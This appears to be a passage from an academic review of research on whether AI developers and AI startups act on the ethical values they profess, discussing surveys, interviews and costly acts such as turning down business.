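Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed training for them. Few interviewees had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Most had learned about responsible AI at work, often by searching for material themselves, and some worried about the quality of what they found. They also criticised training that mainly taught people to use a toolkit or comply with company procedures. All 16 practitioners already had some experience of responsible AI, so other developers may have learned less.

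Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026), in *PerspectiveCoach*, tested a chatbot meant to help developers consider how their design decisions affect marginalised users. They recruited 18 professional front-end developers, who build the parts of software that users see, and asked them to imagine working for a large social media platform. Each read a real user's post about the public sexualisation and harassment of Muslim women during Eid. Over five rounds, the chatbot prompted them to restate the user's experience in their own words and gave feedback. The whole study took about 45 minutes.

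The developers liked the tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with five positive statements ranged from 4.58 to 4.74, and they agreed most that it helped them consider other perspectives. (The averages correspond to 19 answers, one more than the number of participants.) These ratings measure only attitudes towards the tool. Olson and colleagues point out that they recruited the developers through a website that ties payment to approval of the work, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

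Olson and colleagues also used software to measure how closely each restatement matched the original post, which comes closer to testing understanding. From a developer's first attempt to their best, average similarity rose by 27 per cent in shared vocabulary and by 6 per cent in meaning. But comparing a first attempt with the best of several will almost always show improvement. If a person's five attempts varied purely at random, the best would be better than the first in four cases out of five. Only 68 per cent of developers improved on their first attempt in similarity of meaning. By the final attempt, average similarity in meaning had fallen by 11 per cent. Olson and colleagues explain that by then the conversations had often moved on from restating the post to discussing the developer's own position and possible technical changes. That is plausible, but if so, the measure can't show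 whether understanding was still improving.

For comparison, four pairs of people from a software research group restated each other's bad experiences with software. Their first restatements were closer to the originals than those of the developers who used the chatbot, but they could talk to the person whose experience they were describing, and the topics were different. A more useful control group would have read the same post and written about it without the chatbot.

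The study did not measure conduct, or even hypothetical design choices. No developer had to decide whether to add a reporting button, restrict who could download photographs or delay a launch, and the researchers did not check what participants did when they returned to work. They propose that a later version ask developers to record specific design changes and revisit those changes in future sessions. Researchers could then check the records against the software.

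## What do AI startups do about the ethical values they profess?

In a startup with six employees, the founder who writes the ethical principles may also decide what the company sells. This makes the belief-conduct gap hard to distinguish from the principle-product gap, because both depend on the same person's values and decisions. Acting on those values might be easier in a small company, where nobody has to persuade a distant head office, but it might also be harder, because losing one customer could put the company out of business.

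The main studies of AI startups appeared between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In these studies, people at startups usually say ethics matters, but the studies give very different impressions of how often those people act on it.

### Useful, but not part of the work

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. Only two of the companies resembled startups, with fewer than 25 employees each. The others were a software company with more than 400 employees, a vehicle company with more than 25,000 and a consultancy with more than 100,000.

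All six interviewees agreed that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but all six said their AI development practices did not. None of the companies had a clear tool or method for doing so.

That "no" makes the gap look wider than it was. Most of the interview covered practical matters, such as whether developers could explain what their system did and how they would handle a mistake, and the interviewees described doing a good deal of work on these. The development lead at a small healthcare company had removed functions to make the system more predictable. Others kept records of who had decided what, or carried out audits. But they didn't call this ethics. The chief technology officer of the other small company avoided the word because everyone understands it differently and people can feel it has nothing to do with their job.

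Other concerns led to less action. At all five companies, someone wanted the developers to be able to understand the system, but only three companies had done anything about it, for example by studying the training data. Those three included both of the small companies.

The interviewees also left the final responsibility to users, but saw little reason for users to know how the systems worked. One company's software made suggestions to workers in paper plants. The workers didn't know how it worked, and the company thought they didn't need to. Without that knowledge, a worker can't easily tell when a suggestion is wrong.

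The healthcare developer said that strict regulation had already settled most ethical questions, so the team thought about ethics even less. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation makes developers take ethical issues into account and raises their awareness of them. The interview supports the first claim better than the second. A company can treat patients' data properly because the law requires it, even if its developers rarely think about why.

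### Does a prototype need ethics?

The same group also studied three Finnish projects developing AI for healthcare and published the full results in 2020. *AI Ethics in Industry* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) lists the projects and the eight people the group interviewed.

| Project | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Statistical tool for detecting marginalisation | Data analyst, consultant, project coordinator |
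| Voice and language tool for diagnosis | Two developers, project manager |
| Language-based tool for indoor navigation | Two developers |

The researchers chose healthcare because they expected developers there to consider ethics more than most. They regarded the projects as similar to startups because the teams worked under time pressure, had few resources and were building prototypes, which real customers were already trying out.

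They based their questions on three principles: transparency, accountability and responsibility. They divided these into 13 specific topics, such as whether anyone could trace a decision to a particular developer, whether the team had prepared for misuse, and whether developers worried about the effects of their software. In analysing the answers, they separated concerns from actions and treated a concern without an action as a sign of weak commitment. That conclusion seems hasty, because five of the eight interviewees were junior staff, who may have cared a great deal about users without having the authority to change the plan.

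| Issue | What the teams did |
|---|---|
| Faults in the code | Looked for and fixed them during development; one team also monitored errors in use |
| Who changed what, and why | Documented the code and used version control |
| Security of personal data | Took some precautions and postponed others |
| Why the system gives a particular result | One team used algorithms it understood; two relied partly on components they did not fully understand |
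| Misuse, or unexpected behaviour after release | Made no plans |
| Stress and other non-physical harm to users | Did not consider it |

The teams mostly acted on issues that any good software developer would deal with anyway, such as bugs, which annoy customers, and version control, without which a team loses track of its work. They tended not to address ethical concerns when doing so had no such practical benefit.

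Several practitioners explained that they were only building a prototype. The data analyst on the marginalisation project thought such an experiment raised no real issues of responsibility. The analyst acknowledged that the tool might affect how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to take useless measures, but played this down because nobody would die. A developer on the navigation tool said the team simply gave it to users to test and told them it was still under development.

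Waiting can make sense, because companies abandon many prototypes and a startup that tests every early version for bias may run out of money before it has a product. But it makes sense only if the prototype can't yet hurt anyone and the team can still change it later. Suppose Ines's company tries out its recruitment model with one client, who uses the rankings to reject applicants. Those applicants lose the job even if the company calls the model a prototype. Early choices about data and algorithms can also be difficult to undo, and a team under time pressure may never decide that the prototype has become a product.

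The developers could think of ways their systems might harm people, but they seemed to do so only when the interviewers asked. If so, the interviews produced some of the concern that the researchers recorded. The developers had mostly failed at the first of Rest's steps, noticing that there was a moral issue, so it would be misleading to say that they had long worried about such harms and done nothing.

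The researchers mainly blame a lack of methods and tools. A checklist might well have prompted the developers to think about misuse before an interviewer raised it. But some developers saw that transparency could matter and still did not pursue it, because it wasn't a formal requirement and their managers had set aside no resources for it. A tool would not have given them time to work on it. The researchers also cite McNamara and colleagues' experiment as evidence that the ACM code had not changed how practitioners work, although that experiment tested only hypothetical decisions.

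Neither study covers fairness in much detail. Vakkuri and colleagues considered it outside the scope of the five-company study, explaining that it was only beginning to attract attention when they built their framework in 2017. In 2022, Vakkuri and co-authors compared the practices of 39 companies working with AI against the seven requirements in the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The companies did not tackle the requirements on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness or on social and environmental well-being. Both are newer to software development than security or documentation, so this result fits the pattern in the healthcare projects.

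The group's survey of 211 software companies, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), covered far more of the industry. According to the IEEE Computer Society, the results were mixed and showed some awareness of the need for AI ethics standards, but not enough.

### Why a costly act is better evidence than a policy

A founder can write a set of ethical principles in an afternoon or copy one from a larger company. Startups that care about ethics have a reason to do this, but so do startups that only want to impress customers. Turning down a paying customer is stronger evidence that a startup cares about its principles, because a startup that doesn't care has little reason to do it.

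Suppose that half of 100 startups are committed to their ethical values and half are not.

| Invented group | Startups | Have a policy | Have turned down a customer on principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 50 | 40 | 18 |
| Not committed | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Share who are committed | 50% | 67% | 90% |

If we know nothing about a startup, the chance that it is committed is 50 per cent. If we know only that it has a policy, the chance is 67 per cent, since 40 of the 60 startups with policies are committed. If we know only that it has turned down a customer, the chance is 90 per cent. Turning down a customer is stronger evidence because committed startups are nine times as likely as the others to have done so, but only twice as likely to have a policy.

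The absence of a refusal is much weaker evidence of whether a startup is committed. In the example, 80 startups have never turned a customer down, and 32 of them (40 per cent) are committed. Those 32 may never have had a customer who asked for anything objectionable.

How much a startup gives up also matters. A startup that refuses its only large customer gives much better evidence of its values than one that refuses a small contract when it already has more work than it can handle. The second startup loses little and may gain some good publicity. Giving up data can also be a serious loss. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) reports that, in earlier rounds of the survey, 83 per cent of AI startups trained their models on customers' data, and about 37 per cent agreed that training data was the most important factor in their success. A startup that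 relies this heavily on its training data could lose its product if it gave up a dataset.

### What startups gave up for their principles

In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI startups directly about such sacrifices. Between January and March 2021, they surveyed founders and other executives around the world and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6 per cent. Their main analysis covers 160 companies, 93 of which (58 per cent) had a set of ethical AI principles.

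Companies with principles were asked whether those principles had ever led them to turn down business, stop using training data or dismiss an employee. The published averages divide the number that said yes by all 160 companies, including the 67 without principles. The last column below divides the same number by only the 93 with principles.

| Act | Companies | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
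|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

More than half of the companies with principles had done at least one of these things. That is much more than the Finnish interviews would suggest, and it is evidence against the view that startups almost never act on their principles.

An earlier summary, *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021), gives quite different figures. It reports that 30 per cent of startups with principles had dismissed someone and only 9 per cent had turned down business. The labels were probably switched, since 30 per cent of 93 companies would be 28, and the paper reports only ten that had dismissed anyone.

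According to the summary, some of the companies that had made no sacrifice may never have faced a conflict. The survey did not record how many companies had faced one, so its results are not enough to calculate a success rate. If 60 of the 93 had met a customer they ought to refuse, the 37 refusals would be a success rate of 62 per cent at best, but if only 40 had, it would be over 90 per cent.

The acts are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against contracts or personnel files. A founder who dropped a dataset because it was full of errors might remember the decision as a principled one. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts might have happened anyway. They adjusted for the companies' age and location to compensate for the low response rate, but they could not adjust for how much respondents cared about ethics. But ethics was only one part of a longer survey about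 running an AI startup, so the invitation was less likely to attract mainly people especially interested in ethics.

In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) also asked all the companies about cheaper steps. Thirty-five per cent had sought expert advice on ethical issues, 27 per cent had offered training on unconscious bias, and 46 per cent had considered gender or racial diversity when choosing training data. The most common step, at 69 per cent, was hiring a woman or a member of an under-represented minority as a programmer, but a company might do that simply because the person hired was the best applicant. Companies with principles were more likely to have taken these steps.

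### Which startups made sacrifices?

Startups that worked with other technology companies to get data were more likely to have made each of the three sacrifices, by 23 percentage points for turning down business, 15 for dropping data and 10 for dismissing someone. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology companies set norms that their smaller partners follow, perhaps because they don't want a partner's biased product to embarrass them.

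Part of the difference arises because startups with these partnerships were also 23 points more likely to have principles, and only companies with principles could say that they had acted on them. If 40 per cent of companies with principles turn down business whether or not they have a partner, this alone would produce a gap of about nine points. The actual gap in turning down business was also 23 points, which leaves about 14 points for some other influence. For dropping data, the same calculation explains about eight of the 15 points.

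The survey question also covered any technology company, not just the giants. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), which used a later and larger sample, reports that 48 per cent of startups had a data-sharing relationship but only 15 per cent had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many of the partners may have had no well-known principles to pass on. The researchers also point out that startups that already have principles may find it easier to attract partners.

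Companies that had dealt with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data. They were not significantly more likely to have turned down business or dismissed anyone. Bessen and colleagues think that complying with the law gives companies skills they can use on other ethical problems. But they counted deleting data to comply with the GDPR as one form of experience with it. A founder who deleted one set of customer records could therefore answer yes to both questions, so the link could partly come from counting the same deletion twice. If the law required the deletion, it would also be hard to call it a sacrifice for the company's values.

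Companies that had raised money before the end of 2019 were about 12 percentage points more likely to have turned down business, but this result was only marginally significant, and funding did not predict the other two acts. The paper's abstract says that startups with money from institutional investors were more likely to adopt principles, but its main regression shows they were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them.

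### What investors and customers reward

Investors can influence a startup without mentioning ethics. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. The value these entrepreneurs stressed most was scientific rigour, meaning good data, honest tests and modest claims. The entrepreneurs found that many investors and customers couldn't judge it or weren't interested. When two entrepreneurs presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed it as a science project or a high-school project.

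Accuracy figures were a particular problem. One entrepreneur said that outsiders wanted to see a number above 90 per cent and did not think about what it measured, so the company might switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the model's three best guesses, and top-5 accuracy counts its five best. If a model that identifies skin conditions scores 84 per cent on top-3 accuracy and 92 per cent on top-5, the company can report a number above 90 by switching measures, without improving the model.

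Another entrepreneur deliberately trained his models on varied data so that they would work for more people. His accuracy figures looked worse than those of competitors who used more uniform data, and his company lost credibility. His experience gives good reason to doubt that the market will reward fairness. For example, a medical startup that tests its model on patients from ten hospitals may report a lower score than a competitor that tests on patients from one, even if the competitor's model would do worse at almost every other hospital.

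Many of the entrepreneurs responded by telling outsiders what they wanted to hear while trying to maintain their own standards inside the company. They complained about rivals who used "AI" as a marketing term, but admitted to doing the same. Winecoff and Watkins treat this as decoupling, though it is an unusual case because the entrepreneurs described their work as better than their advertising.

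That account deserves some caution, since blaming ignorant investors is a good excuse. Winecoff and Watkins did not examine the companies' models, so the interviews are their only evidence of high internal standards.

Some entrepreneurs resisted the pressure. One had refused requests from clients and sought investors who shared the company's values and would accept losing some revenue. Several avoided venture capital, the usual source of money for fast-growing startups, because they expected the investors to demand hype and rapid growth. Some chose crowdfunding, in which many small investors each have little control. But one entrepreneur called being able to decline money a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins point out that women and Black and Latino founders raise less money than others and so have fewer investors to choose from.

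The entrepreneurs were less consistent about fairness than about rigour. Three had designed their models to work equally well for different demographic groups. Others knew that models can reproduce racial bias but thought that race was irrelevant to their product, or that bias was a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Four hoped to build their ethical values into the product or business later but had made little progress, much like the Finnish developers with their prototypes. Winecoff and Watkins suggest appealing to the entrepreneurs' existing commitment to rigour, because a model that fails for some groups is also less accurate. This argument might persuade founders who see fairness as political but take pride in good statistics.

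Entrepreneurs' attitudes to the law also depended on whether it matched their values. Most supported privacy rules, and some protected privacy more than the law yet required. Those who dealt with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical products in the United States, mostly found its process slow and expensive. They accepted that patients need protection, but some looked for loopholes or grey areas that would let them avoid seeking approval. One executive said that, partly because of the demands of approval, her company had decided to drop products she thought could save lives and pursue one that was more profitable but less useful.

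Impink found that startups that had acted on an ethics policy, by dropping data, turning down business or hiring minority programmers, went on to raise more venture capital, while those that only had a policy did not. Investors may see costly acts as a sign of a well-run company and ignore policies because anyone can write one. But it is at least as likely that successful startups can better afford to turn customers away and would have raised the money anyway.

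### Giving employees a say

*German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"* (Sloane and Zakrzewski, 2022) draws on 64 interviews, about two-thirds of them with founders or co-founders. In one case it describes, employees put pressure on their company, a startup that used image recognition to improve factory production. They wanted to be able to refuse work for the military. Management set up an ethics council of an employee, a doctoral candidate and a student, which surveyed the staff about what mattered to them and turned the answers into a scoring sheet.

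Employees then scored each new client or project, giving higher scores to more troubling ones. The company accepted those whose average score fell below a threshold, and the council discussed those just above it. Senior management rejected the extreme cases. Unlike a general statement about responsible AI, this procedure was used whenever the company considered a new client. But the founders effectively made every decision, so employees could influence the outcome but not veto it.

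An interviewee explained that the company did this because it needed to attract talented young people who would work for lower salaries. It offered them free beer, cereal and a real part in decisions so that they would like working there. Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that ethics at the startups they studied served business needs such as recruitment and retention, and did not arise from altruism.

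The procedure can still be genuine if the company's motive is to keep its engineers, since it may turn down an arms manufacturer for that reason. The motive matters more for how long the practice will last. A company that listens to its engineers only because they are hard to replace may stop when engineers are plentiful. It could also use the vote to make employees feel better about clients it has already decided to accept.

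Almost everyone Sloane and Zakrzewski spoke to about ethics mentioned refusing military work. This is another statement that a startup with no military customers can make without changing what it does. Choosing clients also doesn't change how the product affects people. Ines's company, for example, could refuse every arms manufacturer and still sell a recruitment model that favours men.

Other startups left more to individuals, expecting employees to speak up about anything that worried them. Some relied on this as a check on the whole company. At one startup, employees met to cook and talk about ethical concerns, such as whether automatic doors with sensors might injure someone, and reported their ideas in an internal newsletter. Another let volunteers spend working hours on an ethics strategy. One employee said the volunteers tended to come from groups that AI might harm, such as women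 and queer people. Such employees may notice problems that others miss, but they also take on extra work that their colleagues can avoid.

The pandemic prevented Sloane and Zakrzewski from observing startups at work, as they had planned. They warn that their volunteers probably came from startups already thinking about ethics. Their examples are good evidence that a small company can build ethics into an ordinary business decision, but not that most German startups do.

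### Are startups just large companies with less money?

Impink argues that startups face many of the same ethical problems as large companies but lack the lawyers, funding, customer data and training to deal with them. This is clearly true of some problems. A company with eight employees can't set up an ethics team, and dropping a dataset does more damage to a company that has only one.

Money does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because earlier funding was at most weakly related to costly acts in Bessen and colleagues' survey. The relationship with company size was also unclear. Three-quarters of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60 per cent of smaller ones. But companies with ten or fewer employees did not differ significantly from the rest, on either principles or costly acts, once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

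Of these studies, only the Finnish study of five companies used the same questions for small and large companies. The consultancy with more than 100,000 employees had no more of a method for AI ethics than the companies with fewer than 25. One interviewee can't speak for an organisation of that size, and another department may have had a thorough procedure. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that developers start considering ethics in their work once their employer can afford it.

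Startups seem to differ more in whom they depend on. A founder who needs money soon has to satisfy a few investors, and one who needs a particular engineer may have to satisfy that engineer. The American and German interviews show that these people can push a company toward its ethical principles or away from them. A founder who doesn't depend on them has more freedom than most managers in a large company to refuse a client or delay a release. Two equally poor startups may therefore treat the same principle quite differently.

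### What has changed since 2022?

AI startups' survey answers about ethics changed little between 2021 and 2024. By May 2024, Impink had 376 replies from AI startups, and 59 per cent of them had ethical principles, compared with 58 per cent in the 2021 survey. The share that had considered diversity when choosing data was 45 per cent, down from 46, and the share that had offered bias training was 24 per cent, down from 27. These differences are too small to show a decline, but they also don't show the growing awareness of responsible AI that Deng and colleagues describe across the industry.

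Investors now say they care about responsible AI. Starting in 2025, three organisations that promote responsible investment and technology engaged with more than 200 venture capital funds on the subject. Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* reports that nine in ten investors see a financial opportunity in it. Winecoff and Watkins's entrepreneurs described very different investors. However, the investors in the project were talking to people who campaign for responsible AI, and seeing an opportunity doesn't commit them to anything. One of the project's own articles, ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, adds in its headline that investors "need to do the work". A better test would be whether they fund a startup that honestly reports 86 per cent accuracy over one that advertises 93 per cent.

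*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers who use generative AI, though not specifically those at startups. About 80 per cent said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, but only 30 per cent said they tested for fairness or bias. Some interviewees described informal practices, such as a quick check of whether a model's output seemed right.

The technology has changed more than the answers. Winecoff and Watkins had already found startups adapting models that universities or large companies had trained, and warned that such models could carry their biases into new products. Impink and colleagues explain that building a large language model from scratch is so expensive that startups are more likely to adapt an existing one. A startup that does this can choose the data it adds but not the data its supplier used. In 2021, Bessen and colleagues asked whether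 companies had stopped using training data that conflicted with their principles. For a startup that adapts a supplier's model, that question now covers less of what shapes the product. If Ines's company built its recruitment model this way today, it could not remove a bias from the supplier's data, but it could still test how the finished model ranks men and women.

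## What do AI developers in general say they value, and what do they report doing?

In studies that cover companies of every size, not just startups, AI developers usually say that ethical values matter, though they rate most of them slightly lower than the American public does. Most also say they take ethics into account at work, but this can mean anything from testing a model on different groups of people to keeping ethics in mind.

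### Do developers start from the public's values?

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed AI practitioners, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and a sample of the American public that matched the census. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had answers from 140 practitioners, 607 crowdworkers and 516 members of the public. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They then rated seven of the values in particular settings, such as a bank's system for rejecting loan applications or a streaming service's film recommendations. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflict.

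Practitioners rated most of the seven values as less important than the public did. The table shows the differences after adjusting for characteristics such as gender, race, political views and education. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point answer scale, such as from "very important" to "extremely important", equals 0.25.

| Value | Practitioners' rating compared with the public's |
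|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10* |
| Transparency | −0.09* |
| Privacy | −0.08* |
| Fairness | −0.06* |
| Safety | −0.06* |
| Performance | −0.05 |
| Human autonomy | about 0 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences, the largest of which is less than half a step on the importance scale. Practitioners' concern was a little weaker than the public's, but participants generally called the values very or extremely important.

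Among the public, 76 per cent also put safety in their top five values. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They could rate fairness lower than the public did and still choose it more often because a top five depends on how each person rates the values against each other. A practitioner who calls fairness very important will include it if they call most of the others moderately important, but a member of the public who calls fairness and six other values extremely important might have to leave it out.

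Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings, because people familiar with machine learning did not rate the values differently from anyone else. Women and black respondents rated most values higher, and the practitioners included fewer of both. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Politics explains some of the interest in fairness, since 52 per cent of practitioners identified as liberal-leaning, compared with 26 per cent of the public.

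These results suggest that developers' priorities differ from the public's, whether or not developers act on them. A developer who followed her own priorities might spend a month on inclusiveness when most of the public would rather she spent it on safety. Developers could therefore act consistently on their values and still not build the systems the public wants. However, all three groups put privacy ahead of performance when the two conflicted.

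Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. If people who answer such a call care more about AI ethics than other developers do, the typical developer's ratings would be even lower. The practitioners' enthusiasm for fairness may also be peculiar to this sample. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and in two of them fairness and transparency ranked below values such as safety and accountability.

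### How many know the principles, and how many use them?

For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of these, 307 had experience developing AI. They rated their familiarity with nine ethics principles and said how often they considered such principles in their work.

| Answer from people with AI development experience | Share |
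|---|---|
| At least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy | 92% |
| At least somewhat familiar with transparency and explainability | 89% |
| At least somewhat familiar with accountability and responsibility | 88% |
| At least somewhat familiar with democracy and the rule of law | 76% |
| Always consider ethics principles at work | 24% |
| Often consider them | 45% |
| Rarely consider them | 10% |
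| Never consider them | 2% |

Privacy was the most familiar principle and democracy the least. On the second question, the remaining 19 per cent presumably answered "sometimes" or preferred not to say.

The gap between awareness and use depends on which answers count as using the principles. If only "always" counts, the share who use them is 68 percentage points below the share who know about privacy. Counting "often" as well reduces the gap to 24 points, and adding "sometimes" reduces it to about five. These comparisons also set awareness of one principle against use of all nine together. Someone who thinks about fairness in every meeting but never tests a model could truthfully answer "always".

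The figures were lower for more specific questions. When asked how they reduced bias, 60 per cent of developers, software architects and data scientists said they evaluated their models' results, 49 per cent said they used diverse and representative training data, 44 per cent said they carried out regular audits and tests, and 28 per cent said they used algorithms designed to take account of bias. Sixty-four per cent were at least moderately confident in their ethical decisions. The specific answers probably reflect actual practice more accurately, because a developer can more easily remember whether she ran an audit than how often she considered a principle.

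Some of those who used none of these methods may not have needed them, because demographic bias was hardly an issue in their software. Baldwin and colleagues handled this better in their questions about personal data. They first asked whether people's systems used any, then asked only the 101 who said yes how they protected it. Encryption was the most common answer.

Managers reported the most familiarity with the principles, while security and privacy specialists reported the least familiarity with most of them, apart from privacy. Eighty-five per cent of developers considered the principles at least occasionally, compared with 75 per cent of requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do. About 92 per cent of quality assurance staff and the same share of security specialists did so, but these figures seem to represent 12 of 13 people and 11 of 12, respectively.

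Among the requirements analysts, 56 per cent always or often included ethics in their requirements documents, and 29 per cent thought that ethics requirements hindered projects. Managers gave a more positive account, with 57 per cent saying that their companies built the principles into products at least moderately effectively, although only 52 per cent said the companies regularly audited their systems for compliance with ethics. The audit figure is more useful because managers who rate effectiveness are partly assessing their own work.

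Role accounted for 15.5 per cent of the variation in how often people considered the principles, but only 2.9 per cent of the variation in how familiar they were with them. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that the norms of a role or organisation influence behaviour more than knowledge does. They may be right, but some jobs also give people more occasions to think about ethics. For example, a manager who writes the company's AI guidelines will consider the principles often, whatever the organisation's norms.

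In Baldwin's survey, Europeans reported less familiarity than others with every principle except privacy, where they matched North Americans, but the regional difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In contrast, Deng and colleagues report that studies of European practitioners consistently show higher awareness, which those practitioners often attribute to EU regulation. The two results may reflect different things. Someone who has spent a year complying with a complicated law may be more reluctant to call herself "extremely familiar" with a principle than someone who has read a summary.

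European developers were more likely than those elsewhere to say they used feedback from users to reduce bias (55 per cent did), while North Americans tended to favour technical methods such as regular data cleaning (47 per cent).

Respondents who said they were more familiar with the principles also said they considered them more often. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about AI regulation could therefore improve practice, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because a person who wants to look conscientious will give high answers to both questions. Two-thirds of the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research but could not select them by job role. The researchers removed 24 responses that looked as if an AI had written them.

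Asked about the ethics statements in their papers, one AI researcher replied, "Honestly I lie", and described repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. This answer deserves more trust because it reflects badly on the person who gave it. Anyone counting ethics statements would have recorded those papers as examples of good practice.

### What developers' work allows

*The Ethical Wisdom of AI Developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) draws on interviews that Griffin conducted with 40 developers around the world in 2022. Thirty-two could name at least one ethical issue in their field and say something about why it mattered. Twenty-seven said that, at some point in the previous five years, they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model.

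Griffin asked the developers where they had gone for help, or where they would go if it happened. Fifteen mentioned colleagues and 11 mentioned managers, while nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics. McNamara and colleagues had found that the ACM code had no effect on people who had it in front of them, and these developers would not have consulted it.

The developers generally thought of themselves as well-intentioned people working with neutral tools. According to Griffin, they often saw their choices as purely technical. Yet one described having to trade fairness against safety when the two measures conflicted. A developer who treats that trade-off as model tuning may settle an ethical question for thousands of people without discussing it with anyone.

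Developers' power to act on their good intentions varied, and some had more than this self-image suggests. Seventeen of the 40 said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product while someone investigated a possible harm. Thirteen said they could only raise the problem with a manager, and seven said they had no authority to intervene.

One developer worked on a model that set credit limits for people who had never borrowed before. The developer noticed that it lent much less to women than to men and told a manager, who replied, "it is what it is." Another developer knew how to deal with an ethical problem, but the company had promised customers a release date, so the aim became to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time." Both developers would probably say yes if a survey asked whether they considered ethics at work.

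Four developers described knowing what was right but being unable to do it, and three of them left their team or company. The volunteers may not be typical, but Griffin promised them anonymity and held most interviews outside working hours, so they had less reason to protect their employers.

Developers may also rely on different considerations when making a decision than when endorsing values on a list. *From Values to Frameworks* describes interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. Each considered three hypothetical dilemmas. In one, an AI agent assigns jobs to field workers, and customers use its recommendations to judge the workers' performance. The agent turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children.

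Most participants rarely reasoned from the 12 values in Jakesch and colleagues' survey and talked instead about the law, company policy or business practice. A software engineer thought the user was responsible and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" But a product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

The study sorted the answers into those that emphasised customers, technical safeguards or ethics, and found that most people favoured the same approach across the dilemmas. One researcher did the sorting and no one else checked it, so the categories are tentative. They also describe people's reasoning, and different reasons can lead to the same act. An engineer who cites discrimination law may correct the agent just as quickly as one who cites fairness.

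For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners who design, develop or govern AI about their experience of bias. Many said that their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards and supported responsible practice inconsistently. They described having to justify work on fairness to employers who cared about deadlines and budgets, and several thought that common rules like the EU's AI Act would help. Nine interviews can't show how common these problems are, and people may criticise an employer to excuse themselves. Still, these accounts resemble those of the two developers in Griffin's study who could not get a problem fixed.

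In medical AI, one value can also make it harder for developers to act on another. Every healthcare study in Deng and colleagues' review found that privacy and compliance rules made it difficult for developers to share internal data with clinicians. A developer who wants doctors to check a diagnostic tool for errors may therefore have to release it with less checking than she would like, which may make her look careless about safety.

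### Has practice changed, or only the answers?

Deng and colleagues found that in studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until they took part in the research. In more recent studies, even people without a responsible AI job could usually explain why these things mattered.

Some of this increase may come from a change in who takes part in studies. As companies create more responsible AI jobs, researchers can recruit more people who hold them, and these people are already aware of the subject. For example, more practitioners considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in a 2019 one, but the two surveys had different samples and designs.

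Vaast, whose work Deng and colleagues review, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that the way practitioners talk about ethics has changed, but people can notice a new attitude around them without changing how they work.

Practitioners' accounts of their daily work have also changed. In the early studies, many had never tested a system for fairness. Others often found bias by chance or looked for it after outsiders complained. Since 2023, many more have described established procedures, and some teams now look for possible bias while still defining the problem. Companies have created jobs such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, and employers now judge some staff partly on how well they document model performance.

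The new jobs are the best evidence of a real change, because interviewees are unlikely to be wrong about whether their own jobs exist. But these jobs are evidence of how companies organise work, and a company can hire an ethics specialist without changing what its other developers do.

Greater awareness also hasn't made this work a daily priority. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025. This count of studies doesn't show how many developers face the problem or whether it has become less severe.

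Even a real increase in testing might not make systems much fairer. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which participants who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to reduce bias just by removing or ignoring that attribute. Ines could make the same mistake with her recruitment model and honestly report that she had dealt with bias. In a 2023 study, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair.

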